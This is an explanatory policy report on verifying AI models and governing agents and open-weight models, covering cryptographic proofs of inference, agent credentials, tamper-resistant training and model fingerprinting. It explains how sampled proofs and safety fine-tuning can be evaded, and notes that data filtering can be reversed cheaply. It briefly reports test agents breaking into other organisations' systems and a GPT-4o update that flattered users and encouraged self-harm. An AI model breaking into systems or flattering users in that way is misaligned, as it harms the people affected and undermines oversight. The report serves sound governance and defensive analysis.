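Similar methods can prove that a company trained a model as it declared. Xia and colleagues report that the VeriLoRA system took 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving a step took about 1,000 times as long as running it. At that rate, proving a three-month training run would take 250 years on the same number of chips.

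*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by having the company commit to the finished model and prove that it reaches a claimed score on text chosen by an auditor. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training lasted. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, proving the operations it covers would take about 131 seconds. This estimate adds up the times from tests of separate operations on artificial data. The proof can't show how much computing the training used or what data went into it, so it would not help to enforce a limit on either.

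### Proving only a random sample

A company could reduce the computation needed by committing to all its replies and proving only those that the verifier later picks at random. At FlashProve's slowdown, proving one reply in a thousand would increase the company's computation by about 7 to 9 per cent. As with the traffic audits, this would catch a company that routinely used the wrong model, but probably not one that did so for a single reply.

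A verifier can also sample within a single reply. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computation in only some of a model's layers, and includes one run on Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers. If a company had swapped the whole model, almost every layer would be different, so a single check would usually expose it. If it had altered only one layer and the verifier picked eight of the 80 at random, it would escape nine times out of ten.

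The company must also be unable to influence the sample. If it derives the sample by hashing its own commitment, it can make new commitments until it gets a favourable one. Song's design allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts. If half the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss it on at least one attempt is no more than:

*2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion*

The design uses three sets of 105 checks. If an outsider supplies the random numbers after the company has committed, 153 checks are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee. Both figures apply only when at least half the computation or half the tokens are wrong. Lowering that threshold to 10 per cent takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving work as the three sets.

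Another advantage of Song's design is that it checks the model the company already serves, within a tolerance for rounding, so no whole-number version is needed. But Song is an independent researcher whose results have not yet had outside review. Proving one response also took 450 seconds, even for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method that checks randomly chosen paths through the network, but each proof reveals some of the model's parameters. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds. Committing to all the intermediate results took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove an answer from the same model.

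### Trusting mathematics or trusting chips

The owner of a machine cannot use it to prove a false answer, even by opening it, attaching equipment to its memory and stealing every key inside. For rival states, this gives proofs a major advantage over sealed hardware. China, for example, could check an American company's proof on Chinese computers without trusting Intel, AMD or Nvidia.

Proofs depend on mathematical assumptions. zkLLM's very short proofs rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. FlashProve and Sable produce much larger proofs but rely on hash functions, which Xia and colleagues describe as plausibly safe against quantum computers.

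Software errors are a more immediate worry. Anthropic's team used Lean, a proof-checking program, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is secure. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A mistake in the fast verifier could let a company forge any number of proofs without touching a chip. A mistake in the prover could leak the model's parameters, though it could not make a careful verifier accept a false answer. Outsiders can at least read and correct the published code, whereas Intel could not repair its existing processors after the TEE.fail attack.

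Sealed hardware is much faster and can run ordinary models on long conversations, so it is more practical for everyday traffic inside a guarded data centre. Proofs are more useful for a few important checks where the hardware's owner is the suspect. As of December 2026, they are still prototypes. Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services, and the code repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artefact.

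## Credentials for AI agents and their users

A proof can show which model produced an answer, but much of the harm an AI agent could do happens on the websites where it logs in, buys things and moves money. Those websites can refuse any agent that has no valid credential. Each site applies its own rule to the requests it receives, so this check works without anyone inspecting a data centre.

Until recently, websites mostly had to rely on automated visitors to identify themselves truthfully and follow the site's rules. A site's robots.txt file lists the pages its owner asks programs not to visit, but compliance is voluntary and any program can give a false name (Srinivasan, 2026, *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement*). Amazon's main complaint in its lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is that Perplexity's Comet browser presents itself as ordinary Chrome.

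### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth replaces the claimed name with a digital signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, is working on the protocol. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key at a fixed web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching secret key. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is contacting, and carries an expiry time.
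3. The request also states where to find the public key.
4. The site fetches the key, checks the signature, and keeps a copy of the key for later requests.

The site can then recognise the same agent next time and allow, limit or block it. This does not reveal whether the agent is honest or who is using it. Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to individual people, because sites could use them for tracking. They also accept that a blocked operator can start again under a new address, since the protocol is meant for honest agents whose operators want sites to recognise them.

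### Telling one agent from another

One company's signature may cover millions of agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID, along with information for anyone who deals with it. The case for IDs is strongest where an agent can do a lot of damage, for example by making payments or contacting people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs could help investigators after an incident and let someone stop only the agent causing harm. But attackers could steal the IDs or use them to single out particular agents and their users.

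Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, illustrates the problem with a human assistant called Ezra, who runs errands for four clients. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* relays the example. If one client uses Ezra to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. In November 2026 the two companies proposed a framework called Trusted Agent Delegation, in which a site chooses how much it needs to know about the user behind an agent:

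| Level | What the site can recognise | How it can respond to abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the agent | Block everyone who uses that agent |
| Session | One series of requests | End that session |
| Account | The same user on later visits | Limit or block that user |
| Unique | The same person everywhere, for example through a government ID | Stop that person from returning under a new account |

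Cloudflare already offers some customers a tool for blocking one account behind a shared agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). The fourth level gives the most accountability and the least privacy. If many sites received the same identifier, they could combine their records into a history of one person's activity, even without knowing that person's name.

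### Paying a bill through an agent

If a customer asks an agent to pay a £60 electricity bill, the bank needs evidence that the customer gave permission. A Web Bot Auth signature cannot provide that evidence. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes the same distinction between identifying who is making a request and deciding whether to allow it.

OAuth, a standard that many websites already use, lets a customer give a program limited access without handing over a password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending such systems to AI agents. Combined with Web Bot Auth, the payment could work like this:

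1. The customer logs in to the bank and approves a limited permission, such as paying existing suppliers up to £100 a month.
2. The bank gives the agent a token, a string of characters that stands for this permission.
3. The agent attaches the token to the payment request, and its operator's key signs both.
4. The bank checks the signature against the operator's public key and the payment against the token's limits.
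5. If both checks pass, the bank pays the bill.

The bank learns which company runs the agent, which customer gave permission and what action the agent is requesting. It does not receive the customer's conversation with the agent or learn what the agent does on other sites. It also cannot tell whether the customer wanted this payment or a malicious web page tricked the agent into making it, though the £100 limit caps the loss.

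The third step requires more than the protocol's minimum. If a signature covers only the bank's web address, anyone who copies it can reuse it on a different request to the same bank until it expires. The bank should therefore require the signature to also cover the exact page and a hash of the payment details. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026).

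To withdraw permission, the customer asks the bank to cancel the token, and the bank refuses the agent's next request. Disabling a stolen signing key takes longer. The operator can remove the key from its website, but Web Bot Auth has no way to alert sites that have stored a copy. In Meunier and Major's example, sites may store keys for a day, so a stolen key could keep working for up to that long after the operator removes it. The thief would still need a customer's token to move any money.

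Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity doubt that narrow permissions will be enough. Agents typically request broad access and get it, and customers may prefer an agent with no limits to one that keeps stopping to ask for permission.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

Banks must identify their customers, but many services need only one fact about a visitor, such as whether they are an adult or a licensed biologist. With an anonymous credential, an issuer checks the fact once, and the person can later prove it without giving their name. *Anonymous credentials* (2026) traces the idea to the cryptographer David Chaum in the 1980s.

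A simple version uses a blind signature. Suppose an issuer certifies that users are adults, using a public key made of two numbers, 33 and 3, and a secret key, 7. Real keys have hundreds of digits. Each result in the arithmetic is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 33.

1. A woman's device picks a random token, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. It sends the issuer 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
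2. The issuer checks her passport and signs the 7 by raising it to the power of its secret key. The remainder of 7⁷ is 28.
3. Her device divides 28 by the blinding number. The result, 14, is a valid signature on the token.
4. She later sends a website the token 5 and the signature 14. The website calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the signature is valid.

The issuer received 7 and returned 28, while the website received 5 and 14. Even if the two compare all their records, they cannot tell from these numbers that they dealt with the same woman. With a real key, practically any other token, combined with a different blinding number, could also have produced the number the issuer signed. The website learns that she is an adult because the issuer uses this key only for adults. The issuer would need another key for licensed biologists.

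The user's device collects a batch of tokens for future visits, and the website records each token so that nobody can use it twice. Other designs use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person show the same credential many times without making the visits linkable.

### What collusion can still reveal

An issuer and a website that work together can get around this protection without breaking the cryptography. The issuer could secretly use a different key for one person, so that the website would recognise that person's tokens. If somebody uses a token a few seconds after collecting it, the two could also link the events by comparing their times. The person's internet address may also identify them.

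*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) proposes defences against several of these attacks. Public records could show that everyone receives the same keys, and devices could collect tokens well before they need them. The credential also hides which of several approved issuers vouched for the user. How well these defences work depends on how many people hold the same credential. If only ten do, a website that receives it has a one in ten chance of guessing the holder correctly.

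Some systems already in use protect users' privacy only if the parties running them don't collude. Apple introduced Private Access Tokens in 2022 to let its devices show websites that they were probably not bots. Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) explains that one party vouches for the device and another issues the token, and that the two could track users if they worked together.

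### Limiting use without identifying the user

A website can also limit how much an anonymous visitor does. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens* describes a credential that works like a prepaid card with a hidden balance. Suppose the credential starts with 100 credits and each request uses one. The user proves that the balance is at least one without revealing it, and the website returns a fresh credential with 99 credits that nobody can link to the old one. If the user misbehaves, the website keeps the credential.

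MoLE combines this with the anonymous credentials described above. A site where the user already has a subscription or a verified phone number gives her an endorsement, and other sites exchange it for a credential with a balance. Her AI agent can also carry the credential. If the agent misbehaves, she loses access, but no site learns her name.

The limit holds only if endorsements are hard to collect:

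*total requests = requests allowed per credential × endorsements held*

If each credential allows 100 requests, a user with five endorsements could make 500 requests, but a spammer who bought 1,000 endorsed accounts could make 100,000. Rate limits help against password guessing and mass copying, which need many requests, but do little against a single request for help with a weapon.

### Personhood credentials

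Accounts and phone numbers don't show that each user is a separate person, because spammers can buy them in bulk. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed credentials that show a user is a real person and not an AI. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) explains that an issuer checks the person, and online services accept the credential without receiving any personal information.

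To stop one person from opening a thousand accounts, a site needs to recognise a credential it has already accepted. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, describe a suitable method for web bots. In simplified form, the device calculates a hash:

*tag = H(secret number, name of the site, current time period)*

A credential gives the same tag each time it is used at one site during one period, so the site can detect a second attempt. It gives a different tag at another site, so the two sites cannot match them. Only the device should hold the secret number, because an issuer that had everyone's numbers could calculate their tags.

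The largest scheme mentioned in the debate over agents is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, which verifies people by scanning their irises. The company told Biometric Update that it had more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person. An iris scan makes it hard to enrol twice, but users must trust the company with unusually sensitive data at least once. A credential also cannot prove that a human typed a particular request, since its owner may have sold it or lent it to an agent.

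### Access to restricted cyber and biology capabilities

AI companies already vet customers before giving them access to certain advanced cyber and biology capabilities. Applicants typically have to tell the company who they are and what they do. The company can then link everything they type to their names, which anonymous credentials prevent.

A licensing body could give biologists anonymous credentials that would show an AI company only that a user held a licence. But if the company could not link any of a user's requests to each other, it could not notice someone assembling a dangerous project from harmless-looking questions, or tell the police who was responsible.

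As a compromise, users could prove anonymously that they hold a licence when they open an account, then keep using that account under a pseudonym. The company could track suspicious activity on the account and close it, and a tag like the one above could stop the same person from opening another, but the company still could not identify the user. That seems acceptable for moderately risky tools, where losing access is a real penalty. For help that could lead to mass deaths, the threat of prosecution matters more and a named account is easier to justify, though neither kind of check reveals whether a licensed biologist intends harm.

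### Which standards are in use

Web Bot Auth is the furthest along. Companies had been using it for more than a year when the IETF's working group adopted it as a draft on 1 September 2026. Cloudflare checks the signatures, and so does its competitor Akamai, according to Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs only some of its agents' requests and advises sites to keep relying mainly on older checks.

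MoLE is at a much earlier stage. The IETF has opened a mailing list for it, not a working group, and its detailed protocols are not final. Rescorla and Barnes also warn that their design has not yet had significant security analysis.

| Scheme | State in late 2026 | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Draft adopted by an IETF working group | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's agent service sign requests; Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes on it |
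| IDs for individual agents | Research proposals | Cloudflare and Amazon have published a format for listing agents' keys, a related but simpler step |
| Trusted Agent Delegation | Proposal from a new coalition | Cloudflare offers early tools to its customers |
| Privacy Pass (one-time anonymous tokens) | Finished IETF standard | Apple, Google's Chrome browser and the search company Kagi |
| Anonymous Credit Tokens and MoLE | Early drafts | Cloudflare and Google are exploring credit tokens for limiting AI agents |
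| World ID | Commercial product | Over 40 million people, according to the company |

### Services that do not ask

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Credentials can help against such agents only at services that reject requests without them, and they do not stop an agent from exploiting a flaw that lets it in without a credential.

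The law may help a service enforce a refusal. Srinivasan notes that since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, US courts applying the main computer-crime statute have asked whether somebody got past a technical barrier, not whether they broke a written policy. A site that requires a signature therefore has a stronger case than one that relies on robots.txt.

But strict rules can drive users away from honest agents. Tools for Humanity's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, said many sites had already locked agents out, and named Amazon and JPMorgan Chase. Cloudflare's Bryan Becker warned that if agents that follow the rules cannot get access, people will use ones that ignore them. Such an agent can pretend to be a person using an ordinary browser, so a site would have to ask people for credentials as well to keep it out.

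### Could this end anonymous browsing?

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, describes how this is already happening. People who browse in a private window or hide their IP address run into blocked pages, demands to register and repeated CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell humans from bots). Because AI now solves these puzzles better than people, more sites ask for an email address or a login instead. *Anonymous credentials* warns that badly designed age and identity checks could produce "a citizen-level transcript of everything you do online".

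Meunier and Major reply that a missing signature is not evidence of anything. They point out that most requests are unsigned and say their protocol gives sites no grounds for treating those requests differently. This describes the protocol fairly, but websites can still refuse whomever they like.

Mozilla has a better answer, arguing that sites worried about bots need to know only that a visitor is within a rate limit, and that an anonymous credential can show this while revealing almost nothing else. Readers who now have to log in could read anonymously again. People with no endorsements, because they lack a phone number, a subscription or a long-standing account, would face the same CAPTCHAs and logins as today. However, if CAPTCHAs no longer stop bots, sites may drop them, and these people would then have to identify themselves or stay out.

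Who issues the credentials also matters. In 2023 Google abandoned a plan under which devices would have certified their own software to websites. Mozilla objected that whoever issued the certificates would decide which devices and operating systems were acceptable, and that websites could then block any browser not on their approved lists. Mozilla's own design lets any site vouch for users and lets each website choose which of those sites to trust. Even so, Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that large companies would have an advantage in setting rate limits, because they observe more behaviour. Agent Community, a website about AI agents, makes a similar complaint about Cloudflare's list of verified bots, which operators must apply to join.

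Rescorla and Barnes would extend anonymity to the bots themselves. A site would learn that a bot belonged to an approved group, but not which bot it was, so the site could not discriminate against a particular company's agent. It also could not ban an individual bot or audit its behaviour, which would probably rule the method out for a bank.

The objection is therefore much stronger for some parts of the web than for others. People already identify themselves to move money, so requiring credentials from their agents there takes away little privacy. People can usually read news pages without identifying themselves, and a site could leave them open to everyone and limit only unusually heavy use. But publishers lose advertising income when agents read their pages for people, which gives them a financial reason to demand credentials from every reader.

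## Safeguards inside downloadable models

A website can turn away an agent that has no credential, but a model on somebody's laptop can answer a dangerous question without contacting any website. An open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up:

*8 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 4 gigabytes*

Some downloadable models fit on an ordinary laptop, and the owner can run them offline. There is then no provider to keep logs, no data-centre cable to tap, and no industrial chip that needs a licence.

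The best open models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, according to estimates cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The paper also explains that users can switch off any filter that comes with a downloadable model, retrain the model to remove its refusals, and pass on the altered copy. Any safeguard meant to last therefore has to be in the parameters themselves. Developers can train a model to resist tampering, keep dangerous material out of its training data, or lock it so that it runs only with a key or on approved hardware.

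### Training a model to resist retraining

Most chatbots refuse dangerous requests because their developers trained them to, and a little further training can undo this. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prevent it by simulating the attacker during training. Their method, called TAR, works as follows:

1. Start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard.
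2. Retrain a copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. (In each step, the software adjusts the parameters slightly after processing a small batch of text.)
3. Measure how well the copy now predicts dangerous material.
4. Adjust the original so that the same attack would achieve less, while keeping its performance on ordinary text.
5. Repeat this 750 times with varying attacks.

If *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the training looks for the *θ* that minimises:

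*a × average of T(attack(θ)) + b × R(θ)*

Here *attack(θ)* is the model after a simulated attack. *T* is low if the attacked model remains unsure about dangerous material, and *R* is low if the unattacked model still handles ordinary text as it did before. *a* and *b* set the balance between these two aims. The biology experiments used *a* = 4 and *b* = 1.

The choice of *T* strongly affected how long the model resisted a simulated attack. It resisted only the first few steps when training rewarded wrong predictions, but resisted throughout when training rewarded uncertainty.

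TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, against 26 attacks that usually lasted 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. The biosecurity questions are a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. RMU is an earlier method that disrupts how a model represents a topic internally.

| | Other subjects | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, average after attack |
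|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 |

TAR held up far better than RMU, but it also lowered the model's scores on ordinary subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity safeguards.

### The 2026 tests

Later tests overturned most of this result. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained a TAR-protected model under five settings. In four, the model scored above 60 per cent on biosecurity questions after roughly 66 to 126 steps. Only in the fifth did the protection hold for 510 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues had already found that TAR was weaker against some kinds of attack that were not used in its training, and a real attacker can choose any of them.

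*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested safeguards that rely on a model refusing requests rather than lacking knowledge. The study applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences, and searched for the settings that worked best for the attacker. Every model became willing to give harmful answers while keeping at least 90 per cent of its score on a general test. One of the defences, TAR, reduced the worst result by 0.12 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. But even before an attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. Smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters suggested that they were just as easy to alter.

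Rosati and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for pessimism about the many defences that work by slowing retraining. Training software has to take smaller steps where the error changes more sharply, so a developer can alter the parameters to force tiny steps without changing the model's answers. The researchers built such a defence and showed that it slows ordinary retraining, but they also proved that an attacker who understands this type of defence can restore the original speed by making the model somewhat larger. Such a defence could still stop a company from accidentally weakening a model's safeguards while adapting it for customer service. Hossain and colleagues found that adapting a model can weaken its safeguards even when the training data is harmless.

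### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

An attacker cannot uncover information that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Software flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In a more selective version, they used a small AI classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the final stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

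The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards withstood, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. This is much stronger evidence than there was for TAR. However, the filtered models were weaker than other open models of their size, and multiple-choice questions are only a rough measure of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

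Filtering also limits only what the model learns in training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented this by scrambling the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. But no combination of defences they tested held up when the model was both retrained and given such documents. The researchers point out that someone who can find such a document could read it themselves.

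Filtering also works better for some harms than for others. It seems to suit specialised scientific facts, but not toxic language or a general willingness to obey, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Casper and colleagues note that offensive and defensive cybersecurity may be too closely linked to separate. They also cite a study in which filtering had little effect on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, so the details of the filter probably matter.

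### The price of putting it back

Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of what the *Deep Ignorance* models processed in training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable text were available.

In their own experiment, the researchers studied models that predict the properties of proteins. Developers usually release these models openly, and some could help in designing dangerous viruses. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. Performance on viral proteins fell, while performance on other proteins barely changed. Retraining the largest model on the missing data cost $47 to $79 in computing and restored its ability to predict viral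 sequences. The cost rose with the model's size, but it would have to be far higher to deter anyone with funding.

Getting good data may be a bigger obstacle than getting computing power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity material used in such tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Lack of data is a much weaker obstacle for viral proteins, because their sequences are already in the scientific databases that developers filter.

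Retraining a model to restore a dangerous ability is expensive, but once one skilled person does it and posts the altered model, everyone else can download it for free. Filtering therefore helps most against people who lack the skill to retrain a model themselves and cannot find a copy that someone else has retrained.

Researchers are still improving the method. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. This slowed their largest models' learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have.

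In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used the documents removed by filtering to train the model in reverse. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of training to bring its medical predictions up to the level of an unfiltered model, against 0.10 million after filtering alone. This advantage grew from 3-fold in their smallest model to 20-fold in their largest. The method had little effect on general text but did some damage to predictions in the neighbouring subject of biology. However, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the text in the original training, and nobody has shown that the advantage keeps growing in models large enough to be dangerous.

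### Separate versions for vetted users

Filtering a subject out of the training data withholds that knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as from people who would misuse it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to produce versions for both groups from a single training run. The developer adds small modules to the model and directs knowledge of each subject, such as virology or nuclear physics, into its own module. Removing a module removes most of the model's knowledge of that subject. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the result closely matched a model trained on filtered data. Producing five versions this way took a fifth of the computing needed to train five filtered models.

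*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports early results from a similar method. A developer could use it to release a reduced model openly while keeping the full model on its own servers, where the credentials described earlier would limit access to vetted users. This separation would offer no protection if the full model leaked.

### Models that need a key

A locked model can be downloaded but is useless without a key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a design in which the developer finds a small set of parameters on which the whole model depends and replaces them with values that ruin its output. The original values are the key, and an authorised user restores them to make the model work normally.

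A customer who unlocks a downloaded model with a key has an ordinary working model and can copy it along with the key. The lock therefore keeps out people without the key but does not stop a customer who breaks the agreement. Controlling the customer as well would require keeping the model inside sealed hardware, which an owner with physical access may be able to open.

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) describes ways to tie a model to particular chips. A soft lock makes the model slow or inefficient on other hardware, for example by storing it in a number format that few chips support. A hard lock stops it from working on other hardware at all. Both use features of the hardware as the key, so nobody has to issue or store one. A soft lock slows unauthorised users down, which matters more to a business than to someone who needs a single answer.

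Governments could also require models to be locked from the start, using chips that encrypt them during training, as a flexHEG would. Under a proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a model could run only on authorised chips unless an oversight body granted a key. Any unauthorised release would be an obvious breach. The proposal presents this as a way to delay deployment, not as a complete safeguard, and would combine it with limits on training.

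*Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses encryption that would let only authorised users modify a model, and describes such methods as promising but at an early stage. Like chip licences, key-based schemes give the issuer power over users, who lose some of the independence that makes open models attractive.

### Tracing a model to its source

When an altered model turns up on the internet, investigators may want to know which company's model it came from. They can look for a watermark if the developer hid one in the model before releasing it. They can also use a fingerprint, which relies on features the model already has and so requires no preparation. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a good fingerprint has to survive changes to the model and must not match unrelated models, even those with the same architecture.

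The method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses prompts that leave the original model almost evenly split between two possible next words. Descendants of that model tend to lean the same way. Suppose that there are 20 such prompts and an unrelated model is equally likely to pick either word. The chance that it matches the original on all 20 is:

*0.5²⁰ ≈ one in a million*

Even a real descendant may not match the original model on every prompt, so a test has to allow some differences. The researchers tested their method on 463 retrained and 230 compressed versions of five models, and it consistently did better than earlier methods. *Stemma* (2026) also tests a model's ancestry from its answers alone, so an investigator could check an online service without seeing the model's parameters.

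*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by the internal pattern behind its refusals. This pattern survived ordinary retraining, compression and merging with other models. It was vulnerable to attacks that remove safety training, and copies altered in this way are the ones a regulator would most want to trace.

A fingerprint reveals nothing about a model's users. It could help a developer enforce its licence against a company that sells the developer's model under another name, or help a court decide who is responsible for a harmful version. But somebody has to find the model before testing it, and the test does not stop the model from running.

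### A decision that nobody can reverse

The decision whether to release an open model is the most private control over it, because the model has no users yet to collect information about. This decision is also the last point at which the developer has full control.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because people were downloading that model's parameters more than 3 million times a month, and removing OpenAI's own copy would not have removed theirs.

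Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that the decision to release a model rests entirely on each developer's judgement, with no shared standards. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, but hundreds of versions without its safeguards have appeared since.

Pre-release tests should include altered copies of the model, as Casper and colleagues recommend. A developer can also offer the model through its own service first, watch for unexpected uses, and publish the parameters later. Neither step covers attacks that people invent after release. If a test misses a danger, the developer can fix a hosted model but not the copies people have already downloaded, so it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence of safety before an open release.

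One careful developer cannot protect the public from a careless one. Suppose that ten developers can each build a dangerous model, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is:

*1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent*

This gate would work much better if governments agreed on a common standard, but that would also give them the power to stop publication for political reasons.

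### The case for open weights

A model on a person's own computer protects them from centralised surveillance better than any mechanism for hosted models. The prompts never leave the machine, and no company or government can withdraw access because it dislikes the user's politics. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that open models increase transparency, let many people look for flaws, and reduce market concentration. For example, the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the frontier.

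*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access would move the danger to places that are harder to see. It compares model weights to encryption software, which spreads instantly, rather than to centrifuges, which inspectors can count. It concludes that governments should concentrate on hardware. This focus is sensible for the largest models but helps little with small ones.

The benefits of openness also do not require every model to be open. A country with several good open models has most of the protection that openness offers against concentrated control, and it loses little of that protection if developers withhold a model that could help someone cause mass deaths. Deciding which models to withhold is difficult because those with the most information are often companies that would profit from keeping their competitors' models closed.

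### Laptops and phones

Private use is already causing some harm. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper explained that offenders prefer them because they work offline on their own devices, where moderation and detection are unlikely.

Bostrom's case for intrusive monitoring is strongest for downloadable models. If a model on a home computer could guide an untrained person through a mass killing, neither checking data centres nor adding a safeguard that somebody could remove for $100 would be enough. But the argument depends on how much the model contributes. Someone planning a biological attack would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and the state can control some of those without reading anyone's prompts. A cyberattack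 may need only a computer, so protection would depend more on repairing the systems it might target.

Closing the gap completely would require software on every personal device that checks which models the device runs or what they produce. A skilled owner could remove that software unless the manufacturer also restricted which programs the device could run. To control small models this way, a government would therefore have to control what people may install on their own computers.

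## The Clipper chip and Apple's phone scanning as precedents

Two earlier schemes would have built enforcement into people's own devices while promising to protect their privacy. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials decrypt them with legal authorisation. In 2021 Apple planned to have iPhones check photos against known images of child abuse. Critics of such schemes argue that whoever controls a mechanism's keys, list or updates can later make it disclose more, even if it limits disclosure at first. The same argument applies to many proposed controls on AI.

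### A key in two parts

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993 because it feared that stronger encryption would defeat wiretaps. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) describes a voluntary scheme in which manufacturers would put a government-designed encryption chip in their phones. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold one part of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow.

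Suppose that a chip's key is 58. One agency holds a random number, 91, and the other holds 67. Adding them gives 158, and dropping the hundreds leaves 58. Neither agency can learn anything about the key from its own number. To listen to a suspect's calls, investigators would do the following:

1. They obtain legal authorisation, normally a court order, and record an encrypted call.
2. They use a key common to a whole family of Clipper chips to read the serial number that the phone sends with the call.
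3. They take the serial number and the court order to both agencies, and each hands over its part of the key.
4. They combine the parts, use the result to decrypt the key for that particular call, and then decrypt the call.

The attorney general would review the procedures for releasing keys, and the White House stressed that the chip gave police "no new authorities" to listen to private conversations. But these safeguards depended on officials following the rules. The chip's key did not change when a court order expired, so an agency that kept a copy could have decrypted the phone's later calls.

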